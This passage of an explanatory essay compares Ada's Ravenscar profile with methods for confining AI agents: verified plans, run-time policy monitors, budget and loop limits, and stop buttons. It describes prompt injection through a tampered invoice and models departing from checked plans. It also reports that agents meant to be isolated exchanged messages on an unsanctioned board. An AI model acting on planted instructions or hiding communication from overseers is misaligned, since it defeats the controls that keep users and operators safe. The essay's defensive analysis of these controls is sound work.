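The rewritten time limit takes nearly 60 lines, while full Ada needs about seven. In He and colleagues' study, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with a written human comment fell by almost half. Ravenscar's workarounds would give people more code to read when they are already reading less. Faults in the workarounds also depend on timing, which is hard to judge by reading the code.

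Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports a similar mismatch from a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. Engineering leaders rated AI-written code higher than their own staff's code at review, but its weaknesses, including in concurrency, showed up in production.

On the other hand, people disliked the profile largely because of the work of writing programs to fit it. GOCE's developers complained about splitting their algorithms over extra tasks, but a model can write eleven tasks about as easily as five, and can rewrite them all when the hardware changes. Philipp's figures suggest that agents can also take over a lot of laborious verification. It is reasonable to guess that models would make Ravenscar less work, but no study here compares the effort of writing to the profile with and without a model. In AdaCore's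 experiment, the agent did not persist with the tedious part, and a person had to step in.

Reviewers could have less to read if the model were not allowed to write workarounds. Engineers would write one package for waits with a time limit, prove and test it thoroughly, and let agents call it but not change it. The reviewer of the heater task would then check only a single call and its 50 ms time limit. Jorvik would help with buffers, because the version with two entries is short and familiar, though the engineer would have to include its queues in the timing calculation.

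## Can an AI agent's multi-step work be confined in the same way?

An AI agent's work can be confined in this way only partly. An AI agent is a program in which a language model does a job by calling tools, which are functions that read a file, query a database or send a message. If the model first writes its whole plan in a restricted language, software can check the plan before any tool runs, much as a compiler checks a Ravenscar program. But many agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no written plan to check in advance, and software can only limit their steps and check them one at a time.

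### Plans written in advance

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) distinguishes offline from online systems. An offline system receives a task description and must return a complete plan or declare the goal impossible. An online system acts step by step and sees the result of each step. In both cases, a validator checks every step against a formal model of the task that is hidden from the system.

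Given enough budget, working online is never harder than planning offline, because an online agent could write the complete plan first and then carry it out. An offline planner can have a harder task because it cannot know what an email will contain, so it has to write a branch for every outcome it can foresee.

Most of the agents' failed runs ended when the agent tried an action whose precondition did not hold. The agents also changed things far more often than they inspected them. Checking a written plan could catch many of these precondition errors if someone has written down the preconditions.

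### The restrictions, one by one

Most of Ravenscar's rules have a plausible counterpart for agents:

| Ravenscar | Counterpart for agents | What an engineer can then work out |
|---|---|---|
| No task creation during the run | No agent may start another | The largest number of agents |
| Tasks share data through protected objects | Agents exchange data only through declared channels | Which agents can influence which |
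| One caller waiting at each entry | A limit on unanswered requests to each service | The longest wait for that service |
| Barriers that only read a stored Boolean | Branches that test stored results and never call a model | Every path the plan can take |
| No interrupt handlers attached during the run | No new tools or triggers during the run | Everything that can start work |

The fourth rule still allows a model to make judgements. The agent can use a model to classify an email as a complaint or not, store the result, and branch on it, as a Ravenscar program can with the result of a comparison.

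Ravenscar bans tasks from ending because a control task should run forever. An agent should finish its job, so it needs the opposite rule, a limit on how many rounds it may take.

### What the limits add up to

Suppose three agents work one after another. In each round, an agent makes one model call and then up to four tool calls. Each agent gets at most five rounds, and each tool call has a limit of 30 seconds. The tools can then run for at most

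```text
3 agents × 5 rounds × 4 calls × 30 s = 1,800 s = 30 minutes
```

If the three agents run at the same time but share a service that handles one request at a time, the worst case is still 30 minutes, because the service may have to work through all 60 calls in turn.

The number of agents grows quickly if agents can start others. If each agent may start two more, down to five levels below the first, there can be 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 agents.

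| Arrangement | Agents | Tool calls | Tool time at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, no spawning | 3 | 60 | 30 minutes |
| One agent, two new agents each, five levels down | 63 | 1,260 | 10.5 hours |
| The same, ten levels down | 2,047 | 40,940 | About 14 days |

A depth limit alone is not enough. If starting an agent is an ordinary tool call, each agent can use all 20 of its calls to start others, and five levels then allow 3,368,421 agents. A limit on the total number of agents is simpler and safer.

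The 30-minute figure is a weaker result than a response time, which covers the completion of a task's work. If a job needs six rounds, an agent limited to five stops with the job unfinished. The arithmetic limits the cost and the number of actions, but it cannot show that the agent will succeed.

### A language for plans

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that comes close to a profile for agent plans. The model writes its plan as a set of states. Each transition out of a state performs at most one action, such as a tool call, and names the next state. A condition called a guard decides which transition the agent may take. The plan below cancels an airline reservation if the booking is recent enough. It condenses their example, with a fault added in the last lines:

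```python
@state
def CHECK_AGE():
    hrs = call(Hours_Diff, resv.ts, time)
    goto(CHECK_RULES)

@state
def CHECK_RULES():
    if hrs < 24:
        goto(DO_CANCEL)
    elif hrs > 24:
        goto(NOT_PERMITTED)
```

A booking exactly 24 hours old satisfies neither guard, so the agent would get stuck. SOTERIA would reject the plan, because it checks three properties before any tool runs:

1. Every tool call meets the tool's precondition, for example that a refund is a positive amount.
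2. The plan can always move on. Every state must be reachable, and in every state at least one guard must be true whatever values the tools have returned.
3. Every path obeys the airline's policies.

One policy requires the agent to confirm, before cancelling a reservation, that none of its flights has been flown. To check this, SOTERIA adds a log of tool calls to its mathematical model of the plan. At each end state, it requires every cancellation in the log to come after a check on the same reservation that returned true. Dafny, an automatic prover, then tries to prove that this holds on all paths. If the proof fails, the AI model receives an error message and can try again, up to eight times.

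SOTERIA also rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier state, so no path through the plan can go on for ever. The language has a construct that repeats an action for every item in a list, so the number of tool calls can still depend on the list's length.

Long plans are hard for a model to get right, so the researchers verified common procedures in advance as sub-plans that a plan can call like tools. With these, GPT-5.4-mini produced a passing plan in 65 of 68 planning attempts, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything itself.

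#### Most of the safety came from the run-time check

A language model also carries out the plan, and in SOTERIA's normal mode it may depart from it. Before each tool call, a monitor therefore checks the call against the policies and blocks it if it would break one. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Benchmark | Tasks | No enforcement: finished | No enforcement: finished without breaking a rule | SOTERIA: finished without breaking a rule |
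|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reservations | 50 | 64% | 52% | 88% |
| Retail orders | 114 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 43 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

None of the four models tested broke a rule when run with SOTERIA. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the monitor appears to enforce the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. They wrote those rules with a model's help, checked them by hand, and corrected some while auditing the results. The higher success rates are better evidence. The last row shows a drawback, since the model finished more of the file tasks when nothing stopped it from breaking rules.

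The researchers also added SOTERIA's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With an unchecked plan, GPT-5.4-mini broke 13 rules and Gemini 3 Flash broke 27. Checking the plan in advance reduced these figures only to 10 and 24. Adding the sub-plans changed them to 12 and 22, and adding the monitor reduced both to zero.

The biggest difference from Ravenscar is that a processor executes the program the compiler checked, whereas a model may read a checked plan and then do something else. SOTERIA has a strict mode that allows only the tool calls the plan lists for the current state. This mode would block a harmless request to look up a second reservation along the way, because the plan does not mention it.

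#### The inputs to the proof

Any such proof holds only if the descriptions it relies on are correct. For SOTERIA, people spent a few hours per benchmark checking 24 to 41 rules. Models are not yet reliable enough to get the descriptions right alone, at least in PDDL, a common notation for planning problems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that model-written PDDL was usually well formed but had the right meaning in only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of cases on one benchmark. A syntax check would therefore miss most of the wrong descriptions.

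The proof also depends on an assumption about the model's steps. *Lean4Agent* (2026) assumes that when a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that meets its postconditions. Like a worst-case execution time, this assumption is an input that the proof cannot check. A program can check some postconditions afterwards, such as that a list of chosen flights is not empty, but checking that a summary is fair is much harder.

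### A fixed plan can still carry bad data

Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay it. An attacker has put their own bank account number in the invoice. The plan "fetch the saved invoice, then pay it" is what the user wanted, and the agent runs every step in the right order, but the money goes to the attacker.

In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) use this example to argue that fixing the order of steps is not enough. In their system, the model writes one complete plan for each request, using only six kinds of step: reading saved data, calling a tool, extracting information from untrusted text, showing output, branching and repeating. An ordinary program then executes the plan and cannot add, remove or reorder steps. The model that wrote the plan never receives the tools' output, so a hidden instruction in a web page cannot change the plan.

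SPA also labels each value by how secret and trustworthy it is, and tracks the labels through the plan before the plan runs. It rejects the plan if an untrusted value could determine part of a sensitive action, such as the destination of a payment. The labels stay with saved data, so an untrusted invoice saved on Monday is still untrusted in Tuesday's plan.

In tests with simulated attacks, the labels reduced the attackers' success rate to 0 per cent for single requests and 0.2 per cent for sequences of requests. They also reduced the agent's completion rate for ordinary single-request tasks from 53 to 29 per cent. Many legitimate jobs, such as paying an invoice, require an agent to act on information from outside.

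CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from untrusted data in a similar way. As Girrens and Wang describe it, one model turns the user's request into code, and a second model reads the untrusted text but cannot change that code. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy on what it accepts. Together, the records and policies can express finer rules than SPA's labels, but the protection depends on someone writing every policy correctly.

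SPA and SOTERIA handle failed plans differently. SOTERIA returns the error message so that the model can repair its plan. SPA stops, because repeated attempts could eventually produce a bad plan that passes. Stopping is safer against an attacker but will cause more legitimate requests to fail.

### Loops with no limit

Even when an agent makes up its steps as it goes, some of its code can be checked before it runs, because ordinary code surrounds the model and decides when to call it again. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts this structure as a graph from programs written with any of four agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents. It can check a graph of 5,000 nodes for structural faults and broken ordering rules in less than a second. Run-time checks are still needed, because the graph shows which steps can follow which, but not what the model will ask a tool to do.

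In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for loops that can keep calling models or tools without a firm limit. An assistant published by NVIDIA, for example, calls a model inside a loop that has no limit of its own. If the reply is empty, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again. If the model kept returning nothing, the code would keep calling it for ever, with a longer conversation each time.

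Their tool examined 6,549 public agent projects and reported 74 such loops. The researchers read the code and confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects:

| Kind of loop | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Agents talking to each other | 14 |
| Steps of a workflow that lead back to earlier ones | 9 |
| Others | 12 |

Fewer than 1 per cent of the projects had a confirmed case, but the tool may have missed others. It also does not check for agents that keep working within a legal loop without making progress.

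Many frameworks already offer a maximum number of turns, but the limit has to cover any outer loop that restarts the agent. If an agent may take five turns per run and is restarted until a second model approves its answer, the total number of turns is unbounded.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents that overspent. In the costliest case, one user lost about 2,150 dollars. Khan searched for projects with such problems, so the collection does not show how common they are. With related requests and design gaps included, it has 110 entries, of which 27 involve retry loops and 11 involve agents that hand work to other agents.

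Handing out work to sub-agents can create a race condition. If two sub-agents share a budget with $1 left and each wants to make an 80-cent call, both can check the budget, find enough, and spend $1.60 in total. The fix, as with the shared account counter, is a single protected procedure that checks and updates the budget.

Khan's solution is a Rust library that relies on the compiler to reject any program that goes on using a budget after handing it to a sub-agent. In a test of the shared-budget fault, a careless Python version overspent in all 30 runs, while the Rust version and a Python version with a proper lock never did. The language rule therefore limits spending no better than careful code does, but it stops the careless version from compiling, which is also the main argument for Ravenscar.

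The budget check needs an upper estimate of each call's cost before the call starts. By default, the library sets aside four to six times the actual cost. For models that reason at length before answering, the estimate can still be too low, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit does not cover.

### Agents that get in each other's way

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent. Repeating a step made up 15.7 per cent of the classified failures, and not recognising when to stop made up 12.4 per cent. A cap on rounds would end such runs sooner but would not make them succeed. The systems used models that are now old, so the rates may have fallen.

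Many such failures are concurrency faults, according to Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. In their example, one agent reads a file of shared functions and starts writing code that calls one of them, while a second agent renames that function. Both do their own jobs correctly, but the resulting program does not work.

The risk is high because a model call may take seconds or minutes, while a tool call can finish in milliseconds. Another agent can therefore change a file many times before the model call ends. Locking the file during the call would prevent the fault but make other agents wait. Ravenscar forbids a task to wait inside a protected object for a similar reason, so a sensible counterpart is to forbid agents to hold a lock during a model call.

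The alternative is to check for changes at the end. Each file has a version number, and the system accepts an agent's work only if the files it relied on have not changed. The system has to check the files the agent read as well as the file it writes. In the example, the first agent writes to a file that nobody else has touched, and the change that matters is in a file it only read. If the check fails, the agent has to redo its work, so the number of attempts needs a limit too.

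Yang and colleagues cite a system in which agents scored 63.3 per cent when each worked on its own copy of the code and the system checked the results before merging them. Without separate copies, the agents scored 55.5 per cent, slightly worse than a single agent's 57.2 per cent. Yang and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which 37.2 per cent of failures came from agents submitting an answer too early. They blame these failures on the lack of a point where all agents wait for the last one. Ravenscar bans the Ada package that provides such points, but Jorvik allows it.

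#### Philosophers again

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave the dining philosophers problem to language models. Five copies of a model sit round the table, and at each step every copy may take the left fork, take the right fork, put its forks down, or wait. In one version all five act at once, and in the other they take turns. The table shows how often a run ended in deadlock, over 20 or 30 runs:

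| Model | All at once | In turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The measure is also strict, because it counts a deadlock as soon as all the forks are taken and nobody can eat, even if a philosopher could put a fork down at the next step. It also counts a run as a deadlock if it reaches 30 steps before everyone has eaten enough. This second rule explains Claude's result when the copies took turns, since they mostly waited for one another.

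Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried the usual fix for deadlock, telling even-numbered copies of Gemini to take the right fork first and odd-numbered copies to take the left. Deadlocks fell from 90 per cent to none in 20 runs. Three rounds of discussion before each move had the same effect, while a single round made almost no difference.

A model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. With no deadlocks in 20 runs, the true deadlock rate could still be as high as about 16 per cent. Software that refused any attempt to take the forks in the wrong order would rule out the circular wait however the models behaved. It would not help with copies that simply wait, just as Ravenscar does not help the heater and the pump.

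### Time limits and stopping

A model call has no worst-case execution time, because how long it takes depends on what the model writes and how busy the provider is. Only an external time limit can bound it. Ada programs usually set such a limit with a select statement, which both profiles forbid, so an agent profile that copied this rule would lose the one feature its timing depends on.

In the example with three agents, a limit of 60 seconds on each model call adds 15 minutes to the 30 minutes of tool time. If the program may try every call up to three times, the total becomes 135 minutes. SOTERIA's strict mode sets no limit on retries after a network time-out. The agent stays in the same state and tries again, so execution can loop even though the plan contains no loop.

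A time limit also leaves the outcome uncertain. If a payment call gets no answer within 30 seconds, the bank may or may not have made the payment, and retrying could pay twice. A Ravenscar task that misses a deadline usually still finishes its work, but late.

The profiles also forbid one task to abort another, but people want to be able to abort an agent's work. A workable compromise is to stop agents only between tool calls. A monitor like SOTERIA's could refuse every further call once somebody presses a stop button. With a 30-second limit on each call, the agent's last action would end within 30 seconds of the button press.

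This can still leave a job half done, for example with a reservation cancelled but no refund paid. Some systems then reverse each completed step, for example by rebooking the seat. Steps like sending an email can't be reversed, so a careful plan would put them last.

### Channels outside the plan

A language rule applies only to code written in that language. The Ada compiler cannot check a thread that a C library starts, and a plan checker cannot check a message that an agent leaves somewhere the plan does not mention. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

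Anything one agent can write and another can read is a possible channel, including a shared folder, a public web page or the text of an error log. Something outside the agents must therefore enforce the table's rule that they use only declared channels, for example an operating system that blocks all other files and a network that blocks all other addresses. An agent that can run arbitrary commands is especially hard to confine, because that one tool gives it access to everything the computer allows.

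### Guarantees about the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems in general. Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. Verification can include checks made while the system runs as well as proofs made beforehand.

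SOTERIA has small versions of all three. Its tool descriptions are the model of the world, the airline's policies are the specification, and Dafny is the verifier. This works because the world is a database, and a few lines can describe the effect of cancelling a reservation. If the database behaves differently from its description, SOTERIA detects the mismatch after the call and halts.

The world model is the weakest part of the wider proposal. A description of an email tool can state that a message reached the server, but not how its reader will react. A proof could show that an agent never sends customer data to an outside address. Proving that its messages never mislead anyone would require a mathematical definition of misleading and a reliable model of the readers.
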